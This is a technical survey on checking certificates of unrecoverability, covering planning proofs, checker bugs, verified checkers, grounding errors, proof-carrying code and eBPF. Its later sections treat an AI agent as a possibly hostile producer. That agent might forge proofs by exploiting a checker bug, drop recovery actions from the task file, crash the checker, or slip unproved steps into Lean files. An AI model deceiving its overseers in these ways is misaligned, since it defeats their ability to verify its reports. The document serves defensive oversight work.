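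All 13 checking failures for h^max were timeouts. Of the 36 for merge-and-shrink, 25 were timeouts and 11 hit the memory limit. The distinction between timeouts and memory failures isn't sharp, because the BDD library seems to slow down to save memory when little is left.

The rates also varied widely between families of tasks. In the sliding-tile puzzles, both methods solved 10 tasks, and the checker confirmed all 10 certificates. In NoMystery, where fuel is too scarce to make all the deliveries, h^max solved 54 tasks, but only 16 of those ended with a checked certificate. An incident with a tight budget may resemble NoMystery more than a sliding-tile puzzle.

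### Closed sets compared with proofs

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with the same limits, 697 tasks and both formats, closed sets and proofs about dead states. In the 2019 thesis, Eriksson ran both again with 3.5 GiB of memory for the planner and the checker:

| Year and method | Solved | Closed sets: written, checked | Proofs: written, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, h^max | 211 | 135, 125 | 168, 167 |
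| 2018, merge-and-shrink | 230 | 200, 163 | 191, 184 |
| 2019, h^max | 225 | 175, 146 | 172, 156 |
| 2019, merge-and-shrink | 242 | 207, 187 | 212, 198 |

In 2018, proofs raised the end-to-end rate from 59% to 79% for h^max and from 71% to 80% for merge-and-shrink. In 2019, with more memory, the gains were smaller, from 65% to 69% for h^max and from 77% to 82% for merge-and-shrink.

Most of the proofs' advantage comes from faster checking. In Eriksson's 2019 comparison, the checker was often ten times faster on a proof than on the closed-set certificate for the same task, and in extreme cases a thousand times faster. The closed-set certificates in this experiment list every explored state as a separate set, so the checker in effect repeats the search. The proofs collect all explored states in one BDD, and the checker examines where the actions lead from that whole set. Building this BDD takes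 the planner extra time, and closed-set certificates were faster to write on 211 tasks, compared with 165 for proofs.

A proof has several lines for every dead end, so proofs tend to be larger than closed-set certificates when most of the states the planner visited are dead ends. Proofs can be far smaller when few of those states are dead ends. For one task in the 2018 experiment, the proof took up 60 KiB and the closed-set certificate 19.2 GiB, more than 300,000 times as much.

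The 2019 data also show what stopped the planners from writing closed-set certificates:

| Method | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| h^max | 38 | 12 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 3 | 32 |

Writing certificates slows h^max down considerably, because it visits states quickly and needs a new BDD for each dead end. Merge-and-shrink uses one BDD for all its dead ends, but the planner must also store a BDD for every state it explored.

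Eriksson tried to avoid the memory failures by writing these BDDs straight to a file instead of storing them first. Merge-and-shrink then produced 214 certificates instead of 207, but the files were on average more than twice as large, because the BDDs could no longer share their common parts. The checker confirmed 189 of the certificates, only two more than before, so the change mostly moved the failures from the planner to the checker.

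### Short reasons make cheap certificates

Some planners avoid most of this overhead because they finish with a single compact reason that covers the whole task. The planner that learns combinations of facts wrote a certificate for every task it solved in the 2019 experiment, and the checker confirmed all but one. PDR, which works back from the goal with lists of clauses, did almost as well in 2020, although the checker had only two hours. PDR's certificates averaged less than half a megabyte. On some tasks, certificates from h^max and merge-and-shrink were up to 100,000 times larger.

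An overseer with little time should therefore first try a planner that looks for compact reasons. The overseer could also limit the certificate's size in advance. A certificate above the limit could still be valid, but the overseer would have to treat the report as unconfirmed.

These results are six to nine years old, and nobody appears to have published a newer comparison for ordinary planning tasks. Recent figures come mainly from related fields.

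### Solvers that must supply proofs

SAT solvers routinely produce proofs as certificates, and *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) mentions that those for complex problems may run to petabytes.

The alternative, proving the whole solver correct, makes every run slower. According to Abdulaziz and Kurz, a formally verified SAT solver is 10 to 100 times slower than MiniSat, a well-known unverified one. A verified checker can be fast, however. GRAT is formally verified and runs faster than the unverified checker DRAT-trim.

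MaxSAT extends SAT from finding a solution to finding the best one, so a solver has to prove that no better solution exists. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025) added proof logging to a leading MaxSAT solver. The solver completed 701 tasks within an hour each without logging and 695 of them with it. Logging made the solver 19% slower in the median case, though a tenth of the tasks took more than 4.6 times as long.

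In the median case, checking a proof took 43 times as long as solving the problem, which Vandesande and colleagues consider too slow for practical use. Their checker, VeriPB, had ten hours and 64 GB of memory for each of the 695 proofs. It confirmed 485, ran out of time on 202, and ran out of memory on 8. The researchers expect improvements from a new checker, from tools that remove unnecessary steps, and from hints like those in the planning certificates. VeriPB would also check the lower-bound certificates for recovery within a budget, so those may be slow to check too, although a short invariant would give it much less to read than the log of a long search.

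*Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) found a similar imbalance for 192 circuits that multiply numbers. In the median case, writing a certificate made verification take 1.34 times as long, adding half a second. Checking the certificate in the proof assistant Lean then took 13 times as long as producing it. The slowest checks took more than six minutes, and Lean used up to 5 GB of memory, compared with 337 MB for the program that wrote the certificates.

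Checking took most of the time in both of these experiments, though people often think of it as the easy half of the work. Developers spend years tuning solvers for speed, and the solvers' logs can contain many unnecessary steps. A checker that can't identify those steps has to go through the whole log.

### Hardware model checking

Hardware model checking is a closer comparison because it tests whether a circuit can ever reach a bad state. A proof that it can't has the same form as a proof that no recovery exists, with bad states in place of goal states. The certificate is a second circuit, called a witness circuit. The checker uses a SAT solver to test that the witness circuit covers everything the original can do and that no transition leads out of its safe states.

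The annual Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC) made certificates mandatory in 2024. It kept the rule in 2025 for its bit-level track, where every claim that a circuit is safe needs a certificate. The case study *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (2025) reports that checking takes only a fraction of the total verification time. Froleyks, who presented the study, reports that the certificates were compact and that the 2024 winner, which writes certificates, outperformed the best earlier model checker, which did not write them.

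The winner, rIC3, is named after IC3, the original name of PDR. PDR also produced small certificates for planning tasks, which may partly explain the low overhead. The overhead isn't always low, however. In one set of hard test cases from the 2024 competition, rIC3 solved a task in 823 seconds, but the older SAT solver MiniSat hadn't finished one of the tests for the certificate after ten hours.

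The software verification competition, SV-COMP, also requires witnesses. But *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes certificates for correct programs and circuits as an active research area where even the format is under discussion. The paper's tool translates only witnesses of errors, which, like plans, are sequences of steps. The paper leaves proofs of correctness to future work.

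### Asking random questions

The limit on length applies to certificates that a checker reads on its own and that leave no doubt. A checker can avoid this limit by using an interactive proof, in which it asks a prover random questions and accepts a tiny chance of error. Every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof, including proving that no plan exists, by the theorem known as IP = PSPACE. The checker's time is polynomial in the size of the task, even if every written certificate would be exponentially long.

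For decades this was only a theoretical result, because the known methods required the prover, the program that answers the questions, to go through all possibilities. Couillard and colleagues made it practical for programs that use BDDs. Their method turns formulas into polynomials, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If p stands for φ and q for ψ, the rules are:

| Formula | Polynomial |
|---|---|
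| ¬φ | 1 − p |
| φ ∧ ψ | p · q |
| φ ∨ ψ | p + q − p · q |

In the six-action database model, the formula for all unrecoverable states was ¬live ∧ (¬snap ∨ ¬key). With l, s and k standing for the three variables, the formula becomes the polynomial (1 − l)(1 − s · k). Setting every variable to ½ gives ½ × ¾ = ⅜, which is the share of states that satisfy the formula, 6 out of 16. A prover can therefore claim that no state satisfies a formula by claiming that its polynomial equals 0 when every variable is ½.

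This works only if no variable has an exponent above 1. For example, ¬live ∧ live becomes l − l², which is ¼ at l = ½, even though no state satisfies the formula. Replacing l² with l makes the polynomial 0, as it should be, and doesn't change its value in any real state, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The method makes this replacement after every "and" and "or", which also keeps exponents at 2 or less.

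The checker starts with the prover's claim about the whole formula and works down to its parts:

1. At an "and", it asks for the values of the two parts and tests whether they multiply to the claimed value. It treats "or" in the same way, with the other rule.
2. Where l² was replaced with l, it asks for the polynomial before the replacement, with numbers filled in for all variables except l. It makes the replacement itself and compares the result with the claim.
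3. It then picks a random number r, sets l = r, and makes the prover justify the value of the polynomial at that point.
4. When it reaches a single variable, it knows the value and needs no answer from the prover.

A prover that starts with a false claim must at some point send a wrong polynomial to pass the comparison in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree 2 or less agree at most at two points. The checker picks r from about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ numbers (the arithmetic is modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1), so the wrong polynomial almost certainly has the wrong value at r. The prover must then defend a new false claim about a smaller part of the formula. This continues down to a single variable, where the checker detects the error.

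For n variables and m operations, the chance that the checker accepts a false claim is at most 4nm/(2⁶¹ − 1). With 300 variables and a million operations, this bound is about 1 in 2 billion. Repeating the exchange with new random numbers squares it.

### Timings for interactive proofs

The prover can answer the questions efficiently because the polynomials correspond to steps that the BDD software carries out anyway. Couillard and colleagues' program blic took about 2.8 times as long to act as prover as it took to compute the BDDs.

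They tested blic on quantified Boolean formulas, which add "for all" and "there exists" to ordinary logical formulas. On 172 unsatisfiable formulas, with ten minutes for each, blic solved 96. The best competing solver solved 98 without writing certificates, and two solvers that write them solved 91 and 87. The researchers also compared blic with one of these, PGBDDQ, on formulas about a game of placing dominoes. The largest satisfiable one gave these results:

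| | blic | PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and certifying | 25 seconds | 4,864 seconds |
| Data sent to the checker | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |
| Checking | 0.95 seconds | 5,141 seconds |

PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, a slow language, which accounts for part of the time difference. The method also did less well on two families of formulas with many variables but very small BDDs, where an ordinary proof is short anyway.

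Nobody appears to have used interactive proofs for planning. Symbolic search would be a natural place to start, because it consists of BDD operations. The checker's time depends on the number of operations, not the size of the BDDs, so a search that finishes in 50 rounds could be quick to check even if its BDDs have millions of nodes. A search that needs a billion rounds, as the binary counter does, would still take too long to check. A planner could instead translate the task into a quantified formula of polynomial size, but the prover might then have to do much more work.

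The overseer would also have to question the prover live, and the prover must not be able to predict the questions, since a prover that knows r in advance can choose a wrong polynomial that has the right value at r. A recording of the exchange is less useful than a certificate, because a third party who reads it later has to trust that the questions were random. Cryptographic proofs can remove the need for a live exchange. Neither method makes it easier for the prover to find out that no recovery exists, which may still take exponential time.

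## How an accepted certificate can still be wrong

When a checker accepts a certificate, it confirms a claim about the file it read. This shows that the database is really lost only if the checker works correctly, the file matches the model that people reviewed, and the model matches the world at the moment of the report. These assumptions make up the trusted base. The program that wrote the certificate is not part of the trusted base, but a hostile one can still search the base for weaknesses.

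### A checker that compared a set with itself

While building another checker in Lean 4, Nicodemus found an error in Helve, Eriksson's C++ checker for proofs about dead states. The error was in the code that checks one of the five basic statements, that a set of actions A is a subset of another set A′. The code looked up A′ twice and never looked up A, so it tested whether A′ is a subset of itself and accepted every statement of this kind.

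The error is serious because of a derivation rule called action transitivity. If a proof has established that the actions in A′ lead from one set of states only into some other set, the rule allows the same conclusion for any set of actions A contained in A′. With the bug, a result proved for one harmless action could be extended to all actions.

Take the lost-key database with *escrow*, which is recoverable, and the set K of states without live records or a key. The honest proof fails because *escrow* leads out of K. A forged proof could replace the failing line with three others:

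| Claim | Justification | True? |
|---|---|---|
| *drop* leads from K only into K ∪ ∅ | the checker tests it | yes |
| all actions lie inside {*drop*} | the checker tests it | no, but the bug lets it pass |
| all actions lead from K only into K ∪ ∅ | action transitivity | no |

The rest of the eight-line proof is unchanged, and it ends with "no recovery plan exists".

Nicodemus gives a more general derivation, which uses the empty set of actions and the set that contains only the starting state. In theory, it "proves" any task unsolvable unless the starting state is already a goal state. Helve rejects that exact certificate because Helve does not allow some statements to have only built-in constants on both sides, but Nicodemus notes that the derivation can be modified to work for specific tasks.

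Nicodemus also expects that unexpected results would have exposed the bug fairly quickly. That is plausible for benchmarks, since a correct planner never produces the false statement. It is less reassuring for an overseer, because an agent trying to get a false report accepted has a reason to look for such errors, and Helve's source code is public. Testing the checker on valid certificates can't reveal that it accepts invalid ones. The overseer should also test it on invalid certificates, such as valid proofs altered by swapping one set for another.

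Abdulaziz and Lammich report in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* that the plan checker VAL accepted some faulty plans. They also report that on some correct plans, VAL crashed and another checker, INVAL, never finished. A crash leaves the overseer without an answer, which is much less harmful than a wrong answer.

### Checkers with a correctness proof

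Nicodemus's own checker comes with a theorem that if it accepts a certificate concluding that no plan exists, the task has no plan. The longest part of the proof covers 32 cases in 487 lines and turns an accepted file into a derivation in the proof system.

At the time of the thesis, in January 2026, the program could not yet check a real certificate. It lacked the code for BDDs, Horn formulas and the other representations of state sets. The BDD library that Nicodemus planned to use still had gaps marked `sorry`, a keyword that makes Lean accept a statement without a proof. The package listing, Reservoir's *validator*, now shows version 0.1.0, with a BDD library among its dependencies. The project's description, Reservoir's *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, presents the checker as implemented and formally verified, but doesn't give timings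 or list the representations that work. An overseer should test the checker on certificates from Eriksson's experiments before relying on it.

For claims with a budget, verified checkers of pseudo-Boolean proofs already exist, including CakePB and PBLean. CakePB, the verified backend of VeriPB, was built with a verified compiler, so users have to trust very little besides the theorem itself. PBLean (Szeider, 2026) turns an accepted proof log into a Lean theorem that other proofs can build on.

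PBLean has two modes, and the one that requires trusting less code is much slower. The first mode builds a Lean proof of every step in the log, so the user has to trust only Lean's kernel, the small program that checks all Lean proofs. The second runs a compiled checking function that has been proved correct once. On a log of 233 lines, the first mode took 20 seconds and the second less than one. The first mode exceeded its one-minute limit on logs of 554 lines or more, while the second checked a log of about 63,000 lines in 200 seconds, about seven times as long as the solver took to find the answer.

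To get this speed, the user has to trust Lean's compiler. PBLean also has the compiler replace one of its data structures with a faster version. Lean does not check that such replacements behave like the originals, so the user has to trust this one too.

A proof that a checker is correct still depends on definitions that someone has to read, and these can be wrong, like the faulty definition of a dead state that Nicodemus corrected. Short definitions are easier to read. Abdulaziz and Lammich count 50 lines for the definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, compared with 163 in INVAL and 224 in VAL. They also proved sanity checks, such as that a well-formed plan never produces a malformed state.

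### Verifying the planner instead

An overseer could avoid certificates by using a planner whose "no plan" answers are always correct. In *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) built such a planner in Lean 4 around the search algorithm A* and proved that it finds a plan whenever one exists.

The proof uses the closed-set argument once to cover all tasks. Throughout the search, every visited state is either waiting to be expanded or has had all its neighbours visited. If the search ends without a plan, no states are waiting, so the visited states form a closed set.

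The planner is slow because it begins by listing all 2ⁿ states of a task with n variables. A task with 14 variables took 24 minutes, and four tasks with 13 to 24 variables crashed it. Behnke and colleagues put the practical limit between 10 and 20 variables. The planner can therefore handle the database examples, and an overseer could use it to test a checker on tiny tasks, but it can't handle a realistic incident.

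A verified planner can be much faster than this. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to write search heuristics, along with Lean proofs that they never overestimate the cost of a plan. The resulting planner solved 281 competition tasks, against 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner without such proofs. However, the guarantee covers only the plans it returns. LeanPlan represents an infinite cost by a very large number B and discards any state whose estimate reaches B, so its proofs do not establish that a discarded state is a dead end. If LeanPlan finds no recovery plan, the overseer still has only a verdict, without a proof that recovery is impossible.

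### The program that writes the question

People usually write planning models in PDDL, a language with general actions such as "restore snapshot x to server y". Most planners need specific actions, so a program called a grounder fills in the names. With 30 snapshots and 20 servers, this one general action becomes 600 specific ones.

Grounding a larger model in full would produce too many actions, so grounders leave out those that seem useless. LeanPlan's grounder, for example, skips an action if it needs a fact that is false at the start and can never change. It also drops actions that h² shows to be impossible and actions that cannot influence the goal. These shortcuts are safe if the code is correct. But if a bug removes the action of restoring the only working snapshot, the grounded task no longer includes that way to recover, and a valid certificate can support a false report that the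 situation is unrecoverable.

The checker can't detect a grounding error, because it reads the task only after grounding. According to Nicodemus, all implementations of these planning certificates rely on the planner Fast Downward to ground the task and write the checker's input. Most of the planners that write the certificates are also extensions of Fast Downward, so the same program usually produces both the grounded task and the certificate. Wang and Abdulaziz's method for deadlines also starts with an unverified grounder.

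Grounders can produce their own certificates. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, July 2026) presents a grounder that logs each step, such as replacing "for every snapshot" with one formula per snapshot. A separate checker repeats the steps from the user's original text and accepts only if it gets exactly the formulas the grounder produced.

They tested it on 515 problems, with an hour and 8 GiB of memory for each. The grounder finished 505. Writing the log took little extra time, and the overhead of checking usually stayed within a factor of two to three. But the checker ran out of memory on 66 of the 505 and out of time on 3. The logs ranged from a few hundred lines to millions. The largest came from problems whose formulas put no limit on which objects they apply to, so the grounder had to write out every combination and then simplify it.

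The method does not yet work for planning models because it handles part of first-order logic, not PDDL. Nobody has verified its checker either. Still, a grounder can use the method to justify its output with tolerable overhead.

Two Isabelle/HOL tools have been credited with a verified grounder for PDDL, but neither seems to close the gap for reports of no recovery. Nicodemus credits the plan checker by Abdulaziz and Lammich, and Behnke and colleagues credit the planner by Abdulaziz and Kurz. According to its paper, the plan checker grounds only the actions that occur in the plan it is checking. This is enough to check a plan, but a proof that no plan exists has to cover every action. The planner reads the output of Fast Downward's translator, according to *PDDL Plan Validator*, the developers' own list of tools (Abdulaziz, Schäffeler and colleagues).

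LeanPlan has machine-checked grounding for simple PDDL models, and it uses the same proof assistant as Nicodemus's checker. Nobody appears to have connected the two. Connecting them would require a theorem that the grounder never drops an action that some plan could use.

Until then, an overseer can use a simple grounder that generates every specific action. It would be far too slow for many benchmarks, but fast enough for an incident model with a few hundred specific actions. The program needs little more than nested loops, so a person can review it in an afternoon. Including useless actions is safe because they can only make a proof of no recovery harder to find.

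### Wrong models and old readings

Even carefully prepared models contain mistakes. LeanPlan tests the assumptions its heuristics rely on before it searches. These tests exposed an error in a training task from the 2023 International Planning Competition. In the starting state, a robot stood on a tile that the model also listed as clear, so a second robot could drive onto it.

This mistake makes the model too permissive, so it could produce a plan that fails but not a false proof that no plan exists. The opposite mistake, failing to list an empty tile as clear, could rule out a plan that works. An overseer can write similar tests for an incident model, such as checking that the service never runs without live records. If a test fails, the model or the reading of the current state is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

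Language models will probably write many incident models, because people have little time to do so during an incident. How often these incident models would lack a recovery action is unknown. The closest evidence is discouraging. A review of the AI-assisted tool labels by Waghmare and Sufi disagreed with about half of those it sampled. An agent that writes its own model will also leave out any recovery function it doesn't know about, so a valid certificate can contain the agent's mistake.

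The starting state can be wrong even if the list of actions is complete. Planning models treat any fact missing from the starting state as false. Abdulaziz and Lammich's formal definition does this explicitly, by adding the negation of each missing fact. Suppose a monitoring program looks for the key in a password vault, and the vault doesn't respond. If the program leaves *key* out of its report, the model treats the key as gone, and the checker accepts a proof that the database is lost even though the key may still be in the vault.

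The overseer should instead list every uncertain fact as true. In the STRIPS models used here, actions and goals never require a fact to be false, so an extra true fact cannot block a plan. If no plan exists when all the uncertain facts are true, none exists whichever of them are actually true, so with ten uncertain facts, one certificate covers all 1,024 possibilities. In the database example, listing *key* as true makes the certificate fail, so the overseer should get the vault working before giving up. If actions can require a fact to be false, this shortcut isn't safe, and the certificate has to cover the possibilities explicitly.

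### Auditing the model

A good first test is to replay real logs. The log of an earlier incident records a series of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the actions a₁, a₂ and so on that led from each to the next. For every step, the overseer's program looks up the model's version of the action and tests two conditions:

pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁  and  sᵢ ⊆ sᵢ₋₁[aᵢ]

The test requires the model to allow an action that really happened and to predict at least every fact that was true afterwards. If the model fails either condition, or has no matching action at all, it is stricter than reality and could support a false report. The test ignores predicted facts that did not come true, because they only make the model more permissive.

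Suppose the March log contains the state {snap}, then a support ticket to the hosting company, then the state {snap, key}. No action in the six-action model adds *key*, so the replay fails at the ticket and the overseer discovers *escrow*.

Logs record only actions someone has already taken, so a company that has never needed its host's disaster backups will have no record of them. A second person or team, preferably including someone from the vendor, should therefore list possible recovery actions without seeing the agent's list. Every action on either list goes into the model and stays there until someone rules it out.

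Comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many actions both have missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the agent lists 12 actions, the engineers list 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the lists are independent, and people and language models tend to overlook the same obscure options.

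Finally, each certificate needs an expiry time. The overseer has to keep checking only the facts about the current state that appear in the certificate's formula. The formula for the lost key, ¬live ∧ ¬key, has two. If the monitoring program reads the vault every ten minutes, the certificate should expire after ten minutes unless a new reading confirms that the key is still missing. The list of actions needs a separate, usually longer expiry time, because vendors add features and staff change.

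Repeated readings also test the model. If the model is right, nothing can lead out of the closed set. So if a key turns up after the checker has accepted the certificate, either the first reading was wrong or something happened that the model does not include. In both cases the overseer should withdraw the certificate and correct the model, even if the key later disappears again.

### Certificates from a hostile producer

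A certificate comes from a source the overseer has chosen not to trust, so the checker has to treat it as untrusted input. The most direct attack is to change the task being proved unrecoverable. An agent that supplies both the certificate and the task file can leave *escrow* out of the task file and deliver a valid proof about the altered task. The overseer must therefore produce the task file and give the agent a copy. The checker should read only the overseer's original, which should be stored where the agent cannot modify it.

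The agent may also try to make the checker run out of memory or time, so the overseer should limit file size, memory and running time, and tell the producer the limits in advance. If a certificate exceeds any limit, the report remains unconfirmed. A script that treats every outcome except "rejected" as acceptance would let an agent get a certificate accepted by crashing the checker.

VAL's crashes on correct plans were segmentation faults, which occur when a program tries to use memory that it shouldn't. In C++ programs such as VAL, attackers can sometimes exploit errors of this kind with a specially prepared file to take over the program. Running the checker in isolation, without network access, protects the overseer's other systems, but an attacker who controls the checker can still make it print "valid".

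For important decisions, a better defence is to require that a second checker also accept the certificate. Different people should write the second checker, in another language if possible. The two checkers should not share a grounder or a BDD library, since an error in the shared part would affect both. Neither should reuse code from the planner that produced the certificate.

Proof assistants need precautions too if the agent writes the Lean files. Pereira and colleagues ignore their agent's report of success. A separate program rejects files that add new axioms or contain `sorry` or `admit`, which skip a proof, or `native_decide`, which relies on the result of compiled code. The program then rebuilds everything and checks that the final theorems depend only on Lean's standard axioms.

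PBLean's faster mode depends on `native_decide`, which LeanPlan forbids. Both choices are reasonable. In PBLean, the compiled checker is fixed in advance and the untrusted solver supplies only data for it to read. In LeanPlan, the agent writes the program itself, so it could search for code that the compiler handles wrongly. An overseer can review a fixed checker once if certificates are submitted as data, but has to repeat the precautions for every submission if they are code.

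## Proof-carrying code: making the untrusted side supply the proof

An overseer who accepts the agent's own task file lets the agent choose what to prove. Operating-system researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to run untrusted code inside the kernel, the core of the system, where one bad memory access can crash or compromise the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The code's producer supplies a proof that the code is safe, and the host system checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed.

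The host first publishes a safety policy with three parts:

- Axioms and proof rules settle what counts as a proof.
- A precondition states what the host guarantees when it calls the code, such as which memory addresses it will pass.
- A verification-condition generator, which is a small program, reads machine code and computes a logical formula. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy.

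The producer runs the generator, proves the formula and sends the code with the proof. The host recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks whether the proof proves that formula, so the host never relies on the producer's statement of what the proof is about. Necula and Lee's checker is about five pages of C, and they point out that a programmer who distrusts it can easily write another.

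### A memory access, worked backwards

In Necula and Lee's example, a kernel keeps a table with two words of memory for each user process, a tag and a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry. It may never write the tag, and it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel calls the process's code with the address of the tag in register r0, so the data word is at r0 + 8. Apart from a condition that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number, the precondition is

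rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (mem[r0] ≠ 0 → wr(r0 + 8))

Here rd(a) means the code may read address a, wr(a) means it may write to address a, and mem[a] is the content of that address. The arrow means "implies".

The process's code adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. The generator starts at the last instruction and works up, adding an rd condition for each read and a wr condition for each write. When an instruction puts a value into a register, the generator takes the condition from the line below and replaces the register with that value.

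| Line | Instruction | What must hold before this line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 ← r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8) ∧ rd(r0 + 8 − 8) ∧ (mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 → wr(r0 + 8)) |
| 2 | r0 ← mem[r0 + 8] | rd(r0 + 8) ∧ rd(r1 − 8) ∧ (mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 → wr(r1)) |
| 3 | r2 ← mem[r1 − 8] | rd(r1 − 8) ∧ (mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 → wr(r1)) |
| 4 | r0 ← r0 + 1 | r2 ≠ 0 → wr(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, go to line 7 | r2 ≠ 0 → wr(r1) |
| 6 | mem[r1] ← r0 | wr(r1) |
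| 7 | return | nothing |

The producer has to prove that the precondition implies the condition for line 1. The only nontrivial step is r0 + 8 − 8 = r0, which holds in the processor's arithmetic only if r0 is a valid 64-bit number. After that, each part of the condition matches a part of the precondition. Checking this proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

### What tampering can achieve

Suppose an attacker deletes line 5, so that the code always writes. The host now computes a formula that requires wr(r0 + 8) whatever the tag is. The old proof doesn't prove this formula, and no other proof can, because the precondition allows the write only when the tag is not zero.

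Suppose the attacker instead changes line 4 to add 2. The formula stays the same, so the old proof still works and the host accepts the code. The altered code accesses only memory that the policy allows, but it writes a different number, which the data's owner may not want. Necula and Lee call their binaries tamper-proof only in the sense that either the host detects a change or the changed code still obeys the policy.

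Unlike a proof, a digital signature would expose either change if someone made it after signing. But it shows only where the code came from, not whether the code is safe.

Necula and Lee also proved that a program never attempts a forbidden access in their model of the processor if its formula has a proof and it starts in a state that meets the precondition. The host still has to trust that the model fits the real processor, that the axioms are true, and that the generator and checker contain no bugs.

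### Four packet filters

A packet filter is a small program that examines each packet arriving from the network and determines whether to pass it to an application. For their main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four in assembly language. The policy allowed a filter to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but to write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, which rules out loops and so guarantees that the filter finishes.

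| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code with proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no help, thousands of times as long as checking it. When the prover got stuck, the programmer had to add a fact about arithmetic, for example that r1 > 0 implies r1 ≥ 0. A host has to be careful about accepting such additions, since one false axiom can allow a proof that an unsafe program is safe.

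Necula and Lee timed the filters on 200,000 packets from a busy university network. Their own filters ran about ten times as fast as filters for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets each instruction and checks memory accesses as they happen. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) reports that they ran about twice as fast as filters written in a safe subset of the language Modula-3. They had an advantage of about 25% over filters that used software fault isolation, which inserts run-time checks into machine code. The last figure best measures what the proofs save, because both versions started from the same hand-tuned code. The other two figures also include the benefit of writing assembly by hand.

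Checking the proof takes time at the start, so a filter has to run for a while before it saves time overall. The TCP filter had to process 1,200 packets before it saved time compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3, and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets a second, 28,000 packets take about 28 seconds.

### Loops and certifying compilers

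The generator can't work backwards through a loop in one pass, because the number of iterations isn't known in advance. The producer therefore has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches the start of the loop. The generator can then treat the code between invariants as separate loop-free pieces.

Necula and Lee tried this on a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for network packets. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard C version. The code and proof together were 1,610 bytes, and checking took 3.6 milliseconds. However, they had to write the invariant by hand, and they considered finding invariants the main obstacle to automating proofs.

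Proofs can also become exponentially large, especially for programs with many branches in a row. None of their examples had this problem, but those were small programs written by people. Extra invariants help here too, because they split one big proof into several small ones.

In a 1997 paper, Necula applied the scheme to an assembly function that adds up the numbers in a list, written as an extension to a program in the language ML. The policy required the function to respect ML's data types. This made the loop invariant easy to find, because it only had to state the type of each register in use.

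A compiler already has this type information, so it can write the invariants and the proof while it translates the program. Necula had built such a certifying compiler for a small language, and considered this approach more promising than proving finished machine code safe, which seemed unlikely to scale to realistic programs. The host doesn't need to trust the compiler, because if a compiler bug produces code that breaks the policy, the host rejects it. However, a certifying compiler mainly proves properties that the source language already guarantees, so a policy about something else, such as releasing a lock before returning, may still need a separate proof.

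### Why few systems adopted it

Proof-carrying code never became a general way to distribute software, probably in part because finding proofs was more work for programmers than using other methods. Java combined type checking with run-time checks, which gave weaker guarantees but required no proofs. Necula and Lee themselves expected digital signatures to be much faster to create than proofs, and also faster to check.

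Another difficulty was that anyone who wants to send code to many hosts needs those hosts to accept the same logic. Necula describes choosing the first axioms "a bit haphazardly" and adding more as the need arose. A policy for one kernel table fits on a line, but a policy for a whole operating system has to be kept current as that system changes.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how later research on foundational proof-carrying code removed the rules of the safety logic from the parts that a host has to trust. The host accepts only general logic and a definition of the machine. Someone has to prove rules such as "a list that isn't empty starts at a readable address" from those, so the proofs have more to establish.

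### Proofs for the Linux kernel

The idea has returned in eBPF, an extended version of the Berkeley Packet Filter that Necula and Lee used for comparison. eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel for networking, monitoring and security. Before the kernel runs such a program, a verifier follows its possible paths and tracks the range of values each register can hold. The producer supplies no proof, so the verifier has to establish safety on its own, and it rejects any program it can't show to be safe.

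Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes u bytes to an 800-byte buffer, where u is between 0 and 800, then writes up to 800 − u more bytes directly after them. The second write ends at byte u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest. But the verifier tracks that write's starting point and length separately. Each can be as large as 800, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600.

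The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Sun and Su presented in their 2025 paper *Prove It to the Kernel*, uses a proof when the verifier gets stuck like this. The kernel builds a formula P ∧ ¬C, in which P describes the path that the program took and C is the safety condition. For the buffer, ignoring some conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, the formula is

0 ≤ u ≤ 800 ∧ u + (800 − u) > 800

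If no value of u satisfies the formula, the write is safe. The kernel sends the formula to a solver that runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. The solver returns a proof that the formula has no solution, and the kernel checks the proof and continues. The proof for the buffer has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps handle the number conversions, and the central one cancels u against −u.

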